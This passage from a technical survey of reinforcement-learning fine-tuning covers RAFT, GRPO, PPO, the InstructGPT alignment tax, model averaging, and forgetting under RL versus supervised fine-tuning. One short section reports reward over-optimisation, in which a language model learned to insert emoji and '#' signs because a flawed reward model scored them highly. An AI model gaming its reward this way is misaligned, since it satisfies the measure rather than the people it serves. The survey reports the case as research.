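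Developers of released models face the same costs. According to the technical report on Qwen-Image (2025), an open image generator from Alibaba, the team used direct preference optimisation (DPO) for the large-scale stage of fine-tuning because it is computationally efficient, then used GRPO for a smaller round of refinement. DPO trains on pairs of pictures in which one is marked as better, and it can use a fixed set of pairs instead of generating new pictures after each update.

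## RAFT: fine-tuning on the best of the model's own samples

Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2023), in *RAFT*, proposed reward-ranked fine-tuning, a simpler way to learn from a reward without a policy gradient. The model generates several outputs for each prompt, a reward function picks the best one, and the trainer fine-tunes the model on it with ordinary supervised learning. The filtered version of reward-weighted regression that Black and colleagues tested works in nearly the same way.

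### Sampling, ranking and imitating

In the main language experiments, each round began with 2,048 prompts. The model wrote K answers to each prompt, where K was 8, 16 or 32, and a reward model scored them. The trainer kept the highest-scoring answer to each prompt and fine-tuned the model on these 2,048 answers in two passes. The updated model then wrote the answers for the next round, and training continued until the reward levelled off.

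Only the ranking within a prompt matters in RAFT. If four answers score 0.9, 0.8, 0.3 and 0.1, the model trains only on the first. GRPO would also make the 0.8 answer more likely, because it scores above the group's mean of 0.525, and would make the two worst answers less likely.

### Why a larger K helps less and less

A larger K gives the model better answers to imitate, but Dong and colleagues give a bound on this benefit. If all rewards lie in a range of width B,

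mean reward of the best of K ≤ mean reward of one sample + B √( (log K) / 2 ).

To see why, let g be the average amount by which the best of K samples beats the mean. For any positive number s, exp(s × g) is at most the average of exp(s × (best reward − mean)), because the exponential curve bends upwards. The best sample's term is at most the sum of the terms for all K samples, and each of those averages at most exp(s²B²/8) by Hoeffding's lemma. Taking logarithms and dividing by s gives g ≤ (log K)/s + sB²/8, and the s that minimizes the right-hand side makes it B √( (log K) / 2 ).

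Going from 8 samples to 32 quadruples the generation work but raises this ceiling by only 29%. The formula is useful for showing how the ceiling grows with K, but not for estimating the size of the gain, because no gain can exceed B and the ceiling is already above B from K = 8 upwards. If rewards follow a bell curve, the best of 8 samples averages 1.42 standard deviations above the mean and the best of 32 averages 2.07.

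The experiments fit this pattern. With K at 8, 16 and 32, the final rewards were 2.18, 2.25 and 2.33. In a separate set of timed runs, training took 5, 6.05 and 7.05 hours. The time grew slowly because runs with larger K needed only 10 to 12 rounds, compared with 15 to 18 for K = 8. But a run with K = 32 still generated roughly 700,000 answers, compared with about 270,000 for K = 8.

### One model in memory instead of four

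PPO, the standard method in 2023, typically keeps four networks in memory during training: the model itself, the reference model, the reward model and the critic, which supplies the baseline. Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024), in *Back to Basics*, list this memory load among PPO's main drawbacks. If each network had 7 billion parameters at two bytes apiece, the weights would take 56 GB, before counting the gradients and the optimiser state.

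RAFT can run its steps one after another, so only one model has to be in memory at a time. The language model generates all its answers and is unloaded, the reward model is loaded to score them, and the language model is then reloaded for fine-tuning. Adding a KL penalty requires a separate step for the reference model. Anyone with enough memory for supervised fine-tuning can therefore run RAFT, but models must be loaded and unloaded in every round.

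Dong and colleagues trained a 13-billion-parameter reward model that agreed with human choices 82% of the time, compared with 76% for a 3-billion-parameter one. But PPO ran out of memory with the larger model on eight 48 GB A40 GPUs, so they used the smaller one for both RAFT and PPO.

RAFT's memory advantage is smaller over newer methods such as GRPO, which has no critic. If a program checks the answers and the developer drops the KL penalty, GRPO also needs no reward model or reference model, so only the model being trained has to be in memory.

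### Reward and fluency on LLaMA-7B

The language experiment used LLaMA-7B, an open model from Meta, and 112,000 conversations in which people had marked the better of two replies. The model first learned to imitate the preferred replies through supervised fine-tuning. RAFT and PPO both started from this fine-tuned model.

| Model | Reward | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | −0.435 | 4.781 |
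| After supervised fine-tuning | 0.772 | 3.781 |
| Then PPO | 2.077 | 4.156 |
| Or RAFT with K = 32 | 2.294 | 4.031 |

Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts a text. A perplexity of 4 means the model is, on average, as unsure as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. On human-preferred replies from conversations kept out of training, RAFT raised perplexity by 7% and PPO by 10%, so both made the model slightly worse at predicting these replies. The test is weak evidence about catastrophic forgetting because it covers only the kind of conversation on which the models trained, and a model could lose its ability in French or arithmetic without any change in this perplexity.

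RAFT took 5 to 7 hours, or 40 to 56 GPU-hours, and the fastest PPO run took 8.7 hours, or about 70 GPU-hours. But PPO trained only LoRA weights, to save memory, while RAFT trained the whole model, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the method. PPO's fastest time and its reward of 2.077 also come from different runs, the first with a KL weight of 0.01 and the second with a weight of 0.1.

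Seven people compared answers to 100 prompts without knowing which model wrote them. They preferred RAFT to the PPO model in the table by 66 to 14, with 20 ties. Against a PPO model with half the KL weight, the result was 44 to 32 with 24 ties, a margin that could be due to chance.

### Over-optimisation and noisy rewards

RAFT does not prevent reward over-optimisation. In an early run, the reward model wrongly gave higher scores to answers with emoji and the # sign, and the language model soon inserted them at random in its answers. Dong and colleagues noticed the problem because the selected answers became less varied, and they fixed it by cleaning or deleting the affected answers before fine-tuning. Such repairs are easy in RAFT because each round's training set is an ordinary text file.

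They also repeated part of Gao and colleagues' experiment, using small reward models for training and a larger one to provide the gold score. Under both RAFT and PPO, the gold score rose and then fell. With the weakest reward model, RAFT reached a much higher peak than PPO but then dropped sharply.

When Dong and colleagues added random errors to the reward scores, PPO learned more slowly and ended with a lower true reward, while RAFT barely changed. Ahmadian and colleagues tested RAFT against REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO), which compares each answer with the average of the others and learns from all of them. RLOO was less sensitive than RAFT to noise and to the KL weight, and it beat RAFT on every dataset and model they tried. RAFT may therefore cope with noise better than PPO but worse than RLOO.

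### Relearning to draw small pictures

The image experiment used Stable Diffusion 1.5, which had been trained first at 256 by 256 pixels and later at 512 by 512. The model generates images well at the larger size but poorly at the smaller one. Dong and colleagues attribute this to catastrophic forgetting during pre-training, before any reward training.

The experiment used RAFT to restore the model's ability to generate small pictures. The prompts were ten class names from CIFAR-10, such as "airplane" and "frog". In each round, the model drew 20 pictures per prompt, an aesthetic predictor chose the best of each 20, and the trainer updated LoRA weights 100 times on the ten chosen pictures. Small pictures improved greatly, including those for class names outside the training list.

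On one A40, RAFT took 8.4 minutes (0.14 GPU-hours) and DDPO took 415 minutes (6.9 GPU-hours) to reach similar scores, though the paper's appendix lists an Nvidia 3090 for the image experiments. RAFT needs less computation per image because it applies the pre-training loss to finished images instead of training on every denoising step.

A 50-fold saving on this task is weak evidence about other tasks. The prompts were ten single words, and the starting model was so poor at this size that large improvements were easy. Dong and colleagues also ran DDPO themselves, and a team rarely tunes a rival's method as carefully as its own. The reward was general attractiveness, so the scores don't show whether the model recovered its old ability or learned a new way to make pleasing small pictures. They also don't show whether it still performed as well at 512 by 512.

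Black and colleagues, however, had found that filtered fine-tuning earned lower rewards than DDPO. Their version generated 10,000 pictures per round, kept the top 10% for each prompt and made 400 updates. To check whether training on older samples was to blame, they varied the number of pictures per round. Generating fewer helped up to a point and then hurt, and no setting matched DDPO's final reward. Filtered fine-tuning also took about as long as DDPO to process 50,000 pictures, though it ran on an older generation of TPU.

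In this comparison, DDPO's developers ran the rival method, so each team has found its own method better. Dong and colleagues measured the time to reach similar scores on an easy task, while Black and colleagues measured how high the reward went for a given number of pictures. Filtered fine-tuning may well need less compute for a quick improvement, and DDPO may well be better for pushing a reward as high as possible.

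### RAFT against GRPO on mathematics

*A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* (Xiong, Yao and colleagues, 2025) compared RAFT with newer methods on maths problems. Three of its authors had also worked on the original RAFT paper. In each round, the models wrote four answers to each of 1,024 problems, and RAFT trained only on the correct answers. A variant called RAFT++ adds PPO's probability ratios and clipping. Reinforce, the basic policy gradient method, used a reward of 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one.

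The table gives average accuracy, in per cent, on three maths benchmarks.

| Method | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 23.6 | 13.1 |
| RAFT | 52.3 | 25.9 |
| RAFT++ | 56.1 | 27.6 |
| Reinforce | 53.9 | 24.2 |
| PPO | 52.5 | 26.9 |
| GRPO | 56.3 | 28.4 |

RAFT++ came within a point of GRPO on both models, although it trained only on correct answers. Training on wrong answers can even hurt, as Reinforce improved most when the trainer dropped problems on which all four answers were wrong. Those problems push the model away from its own answers without showing it a correct one. GRPO drops them automatically because it gives all four answers an advantage of zero. Xiong and colleagues conclude that this filtering explains most of GRPO's lead over Reinforce, and that dividing by the standard deviation adds little.

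RAFT++ learned faster than GRPO for about 100 rounds, but then slowed as the model's entropy fell, and GRPO overtook it. Entropy measures how widely a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. A model with low entropy writes similar answers each time, so it rarely finds new solutions to learn from. On the Llama model, a looser upper clipping limit, which lets unlikely tokens gain probability faster, kept entropy higher and improved results in later rounds.

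### Fewer ways to be right

The accuracies above are averages over single answers, so they can't show whether a model has lost alternative solutions. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) measured this with pass@k. They trained one copy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on only its correct answers, which is close to RAFT with a right-or-wrong reward, and another on only its wrong answers. They then sampled 256 answers to each test problem in MATH, a set of competition problems.

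| Training | pass@1 | pass@8 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 | 88.4 | 96.9 |
| Correct answers only | 74.1 | 84.1 | 91.2 |
| Wrong answers only | 75.7 | 90.1 | 96.9 |
| GRPO | 76.3 | 88.4 | 95.5 |

Training on successes raised the model's single-attempt accuracy by 11 points, but the share of problems it failed in all 256 attempts rose from 3.1% to 8.8%. The untrained model did better when given four or more attempts. GRPO caused a much smaller loss, and training only on wrong answers caused none.

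Zhu and colleagues explain the difference by looking at how an update changes the score of each possible next token. Suppose the next token could be A, B or C, with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and that A and B lead to correct solutions while C leads to a wrong one. If the model samples A and succeeds, the update raises A's score by 0.5 and lowers B's by 0.3 and C's by 0.2, up to a common factor, so B loses more than C even though B is also correct. If the model samples C and fails, the update lowers C's score by 0.8 and raises both correct tokens, A by 0.5 and B by 0.3.

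B also gains whenever the model samples it and succeeds, but the model samples it less often than A, so B can fall further behind. GRPO has the same weakness. In a small simulation with three equally good answers, *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) found that GRPO settled on one even when all three started with the same probability. Keeping only successes makes the problem worse. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that entropy fell most when training excluded every token with a negative advantage.

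Training only on failures is also risky. In *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Tang, Zhan and colleagues (2025) repeated the test on three models. Qwen3-8B-Base made no steady progress when trained only on its wrong answers, and eventually produced garbled text. When trained only on its correct answers, it learned to guess the result without working through the problem. A distilled DeepSeek model got worse when trained on either kind of answer alone and improved only when trained on both.

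RAFT's original experiment could not have detected this loss. Dong and colleagues found that RAFT with K = 32 produced more distinct word pairs, a measure of variety, than the model it started from, but they counted these pairs across the whole test set. A model can use a wide vocabulary across thousands of prompts while giving nearly the same answer each time it gets the same prompt.

### Lost rhymes in Llama 2

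Meta used the same best-of-K training on a much larger scale for the 70-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2. According to the technical report *Llama 2* (2023), the first four versions tuned on human preferences relied on it alone, and Meta added PPO afterwards. The third version trained only on samples from the second. It was better overall but worse at writing rhyming poems. The developers noticed this by reading its output and described it as forgetting.

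A likely cause is that each version could learn only from what the previous one still did well. If the second version rarely rhymed, its best answers contained few rhymes for the third to imitate. The developers then added the top samples from all earlier versions to the training set. They report that this fixed the problem and considerably improved performance, though they give no figures. Mixing in old samples is simple because RAFT-style training imitates stored text, whereas a policy gradient would have to correct for an earlier model having written them.

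## The alignment tax: abilities lost when language models are tuned on human feedback

Meta's developers noticed the lost rhymes in Llama 2 by reading its poems. OpenAI had measured similar losses a year earlier, using standard benchmarks. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI tuned GPT-3 into InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. The tuned model was more helpful but worse at several older tasks, a loss the researchers called an alignment tax.

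### What InstructGPT lost

About 40 contractors wrote example answers to prompts and ranked answers from different models. To make InstructGPT, OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 on the examples, trained a reward model on the rankings, then used PPO to raise the reward, with a KL penalty for drifting from the supervised model. People preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 85% of the time.

The table shows scores for the 175-billion-parameter models when the prompt included a few solved examples. SQuADv2 and DROP test reading comprehension, HellaSwag tests whether a model can pick the most plausible continuation of a text, and the last row gives translation scores.

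| Benchmark | GPT-3 | Supervised only | PPO | PPO with pre-training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| HellaSwag | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |
| French to English | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |

With PPO alone, scores fell 18 points on SQuADv2 and 13 on translation. Some scores rose, including one for judging whether a passage supports a claim, from 61 to 71. PPO started from a separate supervised model with less training on the examples, so the columns are not successive stages of one run.

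On DROP without solved examples in the prompt, GPT-3 scored 27.5, the supervised model 15.8 and the PPO model 13.1, so most of the loss appeared after supervised training alone. Yet the supervised model matched GPT-3 when the prompt included examples, so it could still do the task. One likely reason for its low score without them is that DROP's expected answers can be as short as "25 to 44", and a helpful full sentence loses points.

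### Mixing in pre-training data

To reduce the losses, Ouyang and colleagues added a second term to the PPO objective:

E[ r(x, y) − β log( p(y | x) / p_SFT(y | x) ) ] + γ E[ log p(z) ].

Here y is the model's answer to prompt x, p_SFT is the supervised model and z is a text from GPT-3's pre-training data. The first term is the reward minus the KL penalty, with β = 0.02. The second term, with γ = 27.8, encourages the model to keep predicting ordinary text well. The trainer computes a gradient for each term and adds the two.

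Mixing pre-training examples into the fine-tuning restored the SQuADv2 score and raised HellaSwag above GPT-3's score, but left DROP two points short and translation three points short. Human preferences barely changed. The team used eight pre-training examples for every answer the model generated, which doubled the training time. With four, the model often got worse at predicting pre-training text as training went on. With 32, early results looked better, but training took several times as long.

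Ouyang and colleagues tried a simpler fix, a heavier KL penalty, on the 1.3-billion-parameter model, with GPT-3 as the reference model. Even at 100 times the usual weight, the penalty did not fully restore performance on SQuADv2 or DROP, and the reward fell considerably. They concluded that the pre-training data itself was critical to recovering it.

This is probably because the penalty, like DPOK's, applies only to the training prompts. In this case, the prompts were about 31,000 mostly English requests from OpenAI's customers, so the model's French could get worse without raising the penalty.

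### The cost of tuning InstructGPT

Ouyang and colleagues give the compute for the 175-billion-parameter model in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is 8.64 × 10¹⁹ operations, or a quadrillion operations per second for a day.

| Stage | Petaflop/s-days | Share of pre-training |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 4.9 | 0.13% |
| PPO with pre-training data | 60 | 1.6% |
| GPT-3 pre-training | 3,640 | 100% |

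Reinforcement learning took about 12 times as much compute as supervised tuning, and pre-training took about 61 times as much as reinforcement learning. If doubling the training time also doubled the compute, around 30 of the 60 petaflop/s-days used for reinforcement learning went to preserving old abilities, six times the compute used for the whole supervised stage. Reinforcement learning takes a larger share of training compute in some newer models.

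### Reward against retention on OpenLLaMA-3B

Most developers can't mix in pre-training data because they don't have it. In *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023) compared this remedy with several others on OpenLLaMA-3B, a small model whose pre-training data is public. They first trained the model on conversations that ChatGPT users had shared, then ran ten rounds of RAFT with 32 answers per prompt and a reward for helpful and harmless answers.

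The OpenLLaMA paper tested common sense with the ARC, RACE and PIQA question sets, reading comprehension with SQuAD and DROP, and translation from French to English. As the reward rose, reading and translation scores kept falling, while common sense scores improved at first and then declined. The paper plots these results but gives no table of scores. Its baseline is the model after supervised training, so its figures exclude any abilities lost during that stage, whereas InstructGPT's losses are measured against GPT-3 itself.

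Each remedy has a setting that controls how strongly it restrains the model. Lin and colleagues varied this setting and plotted the reward against the benchmark score to get a trade-off curve for each remedy. One remedy is better than another if its curve is higher, meaning the model keeps more of its old ability at the same reward.

Four methods reduced forgetting but also lowered the reward: stopping training early, penalising changes to the weights, training only LoRA weights, and distillation, which penalises differences from the old model's predictions. Model averaging, which blends the weights from before and after reward training, gave a better trade-off between reward and forgetting than nearly all of them. In separate PPO runs, it also did much better than KL penalties of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2.

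Mixing in pre-training data did better than averaging on reading comprehension but worse on common sense and translation. Even the largest mix, 1.6 billion tokens, was about 0.13% of the 1.2 trillion pre-training tokens, so it may have contained too little text relevant to some abilities. InstructGPT's success with mixing may partly reflect the choice of tests. Ouyang and colleagues tested different weights for the pre-training data on SQuADv2 and DROP, which both measure reading comprehension, the one area where mixing did best here.

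### Averaging two weights

Model averaging uses the formula

averaged weights = (1 − α) × weights before + α × weights after,

where α runs from 0 to 1. Suppose a model has only two weights, which are (1.0, 2.0) before reward training and (3.0, 1.0) after it. With α = 0.5, the averaged model has weights (2.0, 1.5).

To see why averaging the old and new weights can help, suppose that the error on old tasks is the squared distance from the old weights, and the error on the new task is the squared distance from the new weights. If tuning changes two weights by 2 and 1, the tuned model has an old-task error of 2² + 1² = 5 and a new-task error of 0. The averaged model has an error of 1² + 0.5² = 1.25 on both the old and new tasks. Averaging therefore undoes 75% of the forgetting and gives up only 25% of the gain.

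Averaging the weights of two neural networks can produce a model worse than both originals. It tends to work when one model is a fine-tuned version of the other, because the error often stays low at every blend between them. A developer can also try many values of the blending proportion α without further training. But merging has since proved unreliable in tests scored by individual answers.

Lin and colleagues recommend α = 0.2 and report that it reduces forgetting without hurting alignment. This is surprising because their formula would then keep only a fifth of the change from reward training, which would lose 64% of the gain in the two-weight example. The result would be easier to explain if the 0.2 applied to the old weights instead.

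### Why layers trade off differently

Lin and colleagues explain the benefit of averaging with a simplified classifier. Each of two models relies on n features, any of which can fail, and the two have m features in common. When the tasks are closely related, the averaged model is as accurate as a single model with

2n² / (n + m)

features. If each model uses ten features and they share none, averaging is like having 20 features. If they share five, it is like having about 13, and if they share all ten, nothing is gained. When the tasks are unrelated, the second model's features don't help with the first task, so averaging brings no improvement.

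Early layers of a language model capture basic properties of words, which are useful for both reading comprehension and helpful answers. Later layers are more specialised. Lin and colleagues therefore expected averaging to help most in the early layers, although their proof covers only a one-layer classifier.

To test this, they split OpenLLaMA's 26 layers into three blocks and averaged one block at a time, leaving the other two as reward training had set them. Averaging the first eight layers improved both the reward and the old abilities, while the other blocks gave different trade-offs. *Alignment is Localized* (Chaudhury, 2025) offers partial support from Llama-3.2-1B. Swapping internal activations between the base and tuned models showed that the middle layers controlled the preferred behaviour, while early and late layers mattered little. That could explain why averaging the early layers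 does little harm to the reward, but not why the reward rises.

Heterogeneous model averaging gives each of the three blocks its own α and searches for the values that give the highest reward. The average of the three values stays fixed, for example at 0.4, so the method can't raise the reward simply by using more of the tuned model everywhere.

Searching for the three ratios directly would require another round of reinforcement learning. Instead, the tuned model answers the training prompts, and the trainer samples about 2,000 answers from the 5,000 with the highest rewards. The trainer then adjusts the ratios to make those answers as likely as possible, without changing the original weights. With six or nine blocks instead of three, the reward rose but reading comprehension fell, probably because the extra ratios overfitted to the reward.

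This version improved on ordinary averaging for RAFT, PPO and DPO. On Zephyr-7B-β, a released model tuned with DPO, it raised reading comprehension from 37.5 to 38.9 and translation from 36.6 to 37.2. GPT-4 also preferred the model's answers to a rival model's more often (9.3% of the time, up from 8.1%). These gains are modest, and the method did not remove the tax completely.

### Whether newer models still pay the tax

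In *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025) compared seven pre-trained models with their developers' instruction-tuned versions. On MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, accuracy rose for three models and fell for four, by no more than three points either way. Calibration error, the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy, was much higher in all seven tuned versions. The table shows four of the seven models.

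| Model | Accuracy before (%) | Accuracy after (%) | Calibration error before | Calibration error after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 27.9 | 29.8 | 0.02 | 0.64 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 42.4 | 39.8 | 0.02 | 0.53 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 49.4 | 47.8 | 0.04 | 0.48 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 43.6 | 43.1 | 0.06 | 0.45 |

A model can keep its accuracy during tuning but lose its ability to signal when it may be wrong. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, average confidence rose from around 40% to over 90% without a matching rise in accuracy. This comparison includes everything the developers did after pre-training, so it can't show how much of the loss came from reinforcement learning.

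The accuracy tax also varies by model. *Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (2025) used an adapter with adjustable alignment strength. At a strength of 2, Qwen2.5-7B's score on GSM8K fell from 82.2 to 65.5, while Llama-3.1-8B's fell only from 57.0 to 54.7. Both models improved on TruthfulQA, which tests whether answers repeat common falsehoods. In *Epidemiology of Large Language Models* (2025), a benchmark of knowledge about real-world distributions, tuned models equalled or beat their base models in every model family, though all performed poorly.

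Supervised fine-tuning can cause much of the loss of ability before preference tuning starts. *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) reports a severe loss from ordinary supervised fine-tuning, and a smaller one when training limits how far each update can move the model.

Some apparent losses also depend on the prompt. Munjal, Christophe and colleagues (2026) found in *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?* that base models beat tuned ones on GSM8K when the prompt contained no solved examples. The drop reached 32.67% for Llama3-70B. With examples, the tuned models matched or beat the base models, much as InstructGPT's supervised model did on DROP.

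Scoring rules can also make a model appear to lose an ability it still has. Yuan (2026), in *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, trained Qwen3.5-4B eight times with a form of DPO that also imitates the preferred answers. Partway through training, accuracy at extracting details from financial filings appeared to fall to 62%. But the model had often written "1" where the answer key had "Item 1", and accuracy was 99% when the scorer accepted both.

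By the end of training, scores had fallen by only 0.55 points on extraction and 3.5 on writing structured commands, but by 30 on sorting queries into five categories. The preference pairs were synthetic and the tasks narrow, so the losses may differ in size for general chat models. *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (2025) criticises studies that report gains on a chat benchmark without showing where the model got worse.

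### Newer versions of the remedies

Hu and colleagues averaged the pre-trained model with the finished one, whereas Lin and colleagues had averaged only the models from before and after reward training. Some blends beat both originals. On GPQA, a blend of 70% tuned and 30% base Llama-3.1-8B scored 33.0%, against 31.5% for the base model and 29.1% for the tuned one. Its calibration error was 0.065, compared with 0.320 for the tuned model. The largest accuracy gains on MMLU-Pro, over four points, came from the 12- and 27-billion-parameter Gemma models. But toxicity increased as the blend moved towards the base model, so a developer has to repeat the safety tests on any blend.

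Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, argue that KL penalties and replayed data discourage forgetting but do not remove the part of an update that causes it. Their method computes gradients on small sets of general tasks and subtracts any component of each safety update that lies along those gradients. For example, if a model has two weights and the general tasks depend only on the first, a safety update of (3, 4) becomes (0, 4).

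Supervised safety training followed by DPO raised the average gain across the benchmarks from 34.0% to 42.7% on Qwen2.5-7B and from 19.7% to 33.0% on Llama-3.1-8B. The protection is approximate and holds only for small steps and for abilities that the chosen general tasks represent. It was not tested with on-policy reinforcement learning.

Replay has also become more practical because some developers now release their training data. For the Welsh and British-culture model described earlier, Drayson mixed in some of the base model's original post-training data and new answers from the base model. The base model's outputs made up 22% of the training samples. With its reasoning mode off, the tuned model scored 81.0% on the instruction-following test IFEval, compared with 79.9% before tuning. Drayson chose the mixture through experiments on a 4-billion-parameter model. The 120-billion-parameter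 model's scores before and after tuning don't isolate how much replay contributed to retention.

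## Whether reinforcement learning forgets less than supervised fine-tuning

InstructGPT lost some abilities during supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and others during reinforcement learning, so its scores don't show which method forgets more. A fair comparison must start both methods from the same model, use the same prompts, and account for how well each model learned the new task.

### Old skills against a new one

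In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared forgetting under RL and SFT on four tasks. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small language model, separately on maths problems, chemistry questions and software tool use. They also trained OpenVLA, a 7-billion-parameter model that controls a robot arm, to pick up a can. For RL, the reward was 1 for success and 0 for failure, with no KL penalty. For SFT on maths and chemistry, the models imitated correct answers from DeepSeek R1 and GPT-4o.

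The result of comparing supervised fine-tuning (SFT) with reinforcement learning can depend on the training settings, so the researchers tried many. For the language tasks, they list 80 combinations of settings for SFT and 10 for reinforcement learning. They tested each trained model on the new task and on six benchmarks of older abilities, including common sense, factual knowledge and programming. They then plotted the benchmark scores against the new-task scores and drew each method's Pareto frontier, the set of models that no other model beats on one measure without doing worse on the other.

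With reinforcement learning, scores on old tasks stayed nearly flat as the new skill improved, but with SFT they fell. The loss was worst in maths, where even a small gain came with a sharp drop. In chemistry and tool use, SFT kept some old ability at first, then lost it quickly as accuracy on the new task neared its highest levels. SFT's trade-off in chemistry persisted in models with 7 and 14 billion parameters. SFT was tried with more settings, which gave it more chances to find a good compromise, so the uneven search can't explain why reinforcement learning did better.

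In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern in four Llama and Qwen models with up to 8 billion parameters. They trained each model on instruction following (IFEval), general knowledge (MMLU) or Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target. They then tested it on the other two tasks, MATH and two safety tests. SFT used correct answers from the much larger Llama-3.3-70B. The table shows changes in percentage points, and a negative loss is an improvement.

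| Model and new task | SFT gain | SFT loss elsewhere | GRPO gain | GRPO loss elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, IFEval | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MMLU | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Countdown | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, IFEval | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MMLU | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Countdown | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

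On Countdown, GRPO learned far more than SFT and still forgot nothing on average. Before this training, Llama-3.1-8B's answers beat GPT-4's 41.6% of the time on AlpacaEval, a chat benchmark. Afterward, they won 42.0% of the time with GRPO and 0.0% with SFT. The SFT model had probably stopped giving normal conversational answers, rather than lost all the knowledge behind them.

Some later experiments had similar results. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) reports that models trained on programming with on-policy methods kept their scores on instruction following, chat and general knowledge. In *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens* (2026), a small reinforcement-learning run lost only 0.2 points on average. But it had gained 2.4 points on GSM8K, so the model may have changed too little to forget much.

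### The nearest way to be right

A task usually has many good solutions, and Shenfeld and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning tends to find one close to the starting model. Suppose a base model gives correct answer A with probability 0.3, correct answer B with probability 0.1 and wrong answers with probability 0.6. If a trainer keeps only the correct samples, 75% of them will be A and 25% will be B. The divergence of this mixture from the base model is

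0.75 × log(0.75 / 0.3) + 0.25 × log(0.25 / 0.1) = 0.92.

A teacher who always gives answer B is also right every time. But a model that copies this teacher perfectly has a divergence of log(1 / 0.1) = 2.30, which is two and a half times as large.

No model that is always right can have a divergence below 0.92. For any mixture q of correct answers,

KL(q‖base) = KL(q‖the base model's own correct answers) − log 0.4,

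where 0.4 is the base model's chance of being right. The last term adds 0.92 whatever q is. The term before it is zero only if q keeps the 75:25 mixture. For the teacher it is log 4, or 1.39, which brings the total to 2.30.

Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, policy gradient training with a right-or-wrong reward converges to the correct solution that diverges least from the starting model. Neural networks don't generally meet those conditions, so the proof explains a tendency but doesn't guarantee the result.

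In practice, GRPO can also settle on one of several equally good answers. A model that always gave answer A would have a divergence from the base model of log(1 / 0.3) = 1.20, about half the teacher's 2.30. A model trained with reinforcement learning can therefore stay fairly close to the base model and still give less varied answers.

### Predicting forgetting from drift

The calculation above, like the proof, uses KL(tuned‖base). To predict forgetting, Shenfeld and colleagues measured the opposite direction, KL(base‖tuned), on prompts from the new task. In the example, this divergence is infinite for both solutions, because the base model sometimes gives wrong answers and the tuned models never do. Real models give every answer at least a little probability. If both tuned models gave wrong answers 1% of the time, and the one trained by the teacher also gave answer A 1% of the time, the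 divergence would be 3.25 for the teacher-trained model and 2.09 for the other. The ranking is the same as before, but the two directions can rank models differently in other cases.

They tested the prediction across hundreds of runs with a small network that had learned to recognise handwritten digits and items of clothing. They trained it further to tell even digits from odd ones, counting any even label as correct for an even digit, and measured how much worse it became at recognising clothing. A curve based on KL(base‖tuned) explained 96% of the variation in forgetting. The KL divergence in the opposite direction explained 93%, and three measures of how far the weights had moved explained between 34% and 58%.

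Reinforcement learning and SFT runs fell on the same curve. When Shenfeld and colleagues chose the SFT labels to minimize the divergence, SFT forgot even less than reinforcement learning. This is good evidence that, in the small network, forgetting depended on which correct answers the model learned, not on the training algorithm.

The relationship between divergence and forgetting is weaker in language models. Divergence explained 71% of the variation in forgetting in Shenfeld and colleagues' experiments. Chen and colleagues found a correlation of 0.52, so a straight line would explain only about 27%. When they trained Llama-3.2-1B on MMLU, SFT on the model's own earlier answers produced less divergence than SFT on the larger model's answers (39.3 against 48.4) but more forgetting (a loss of 34.6 points against 28.9).

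Other tests gave mixed results. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) fine-tuned models on GSM8K and found that safety and helpfulness scores fell as the divergence grew, though they fell less in larger models. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) found a moderate positive correlation between divergence and forgetting on one dataset and often a negative one on another, with only six models in each comparison. In *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens*, two models had drifted almost equally far by another measure of distance, but one kept 95% of its old performance and the other 83%. A large divergence on the new task is a useful warning sign of forgetting, but it doesn't reliably show which of two models has forgotten more.

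### Attention heads kept and lost

Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, looked for an explanation inside the network. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on science questions and compared its circuits, which in this study were groups of attention heads that produce a particular behaviour. Attention heads move information between tokens. To find a circuit, they searched for a small set of heads whose activity they could replace to change the model's answer.

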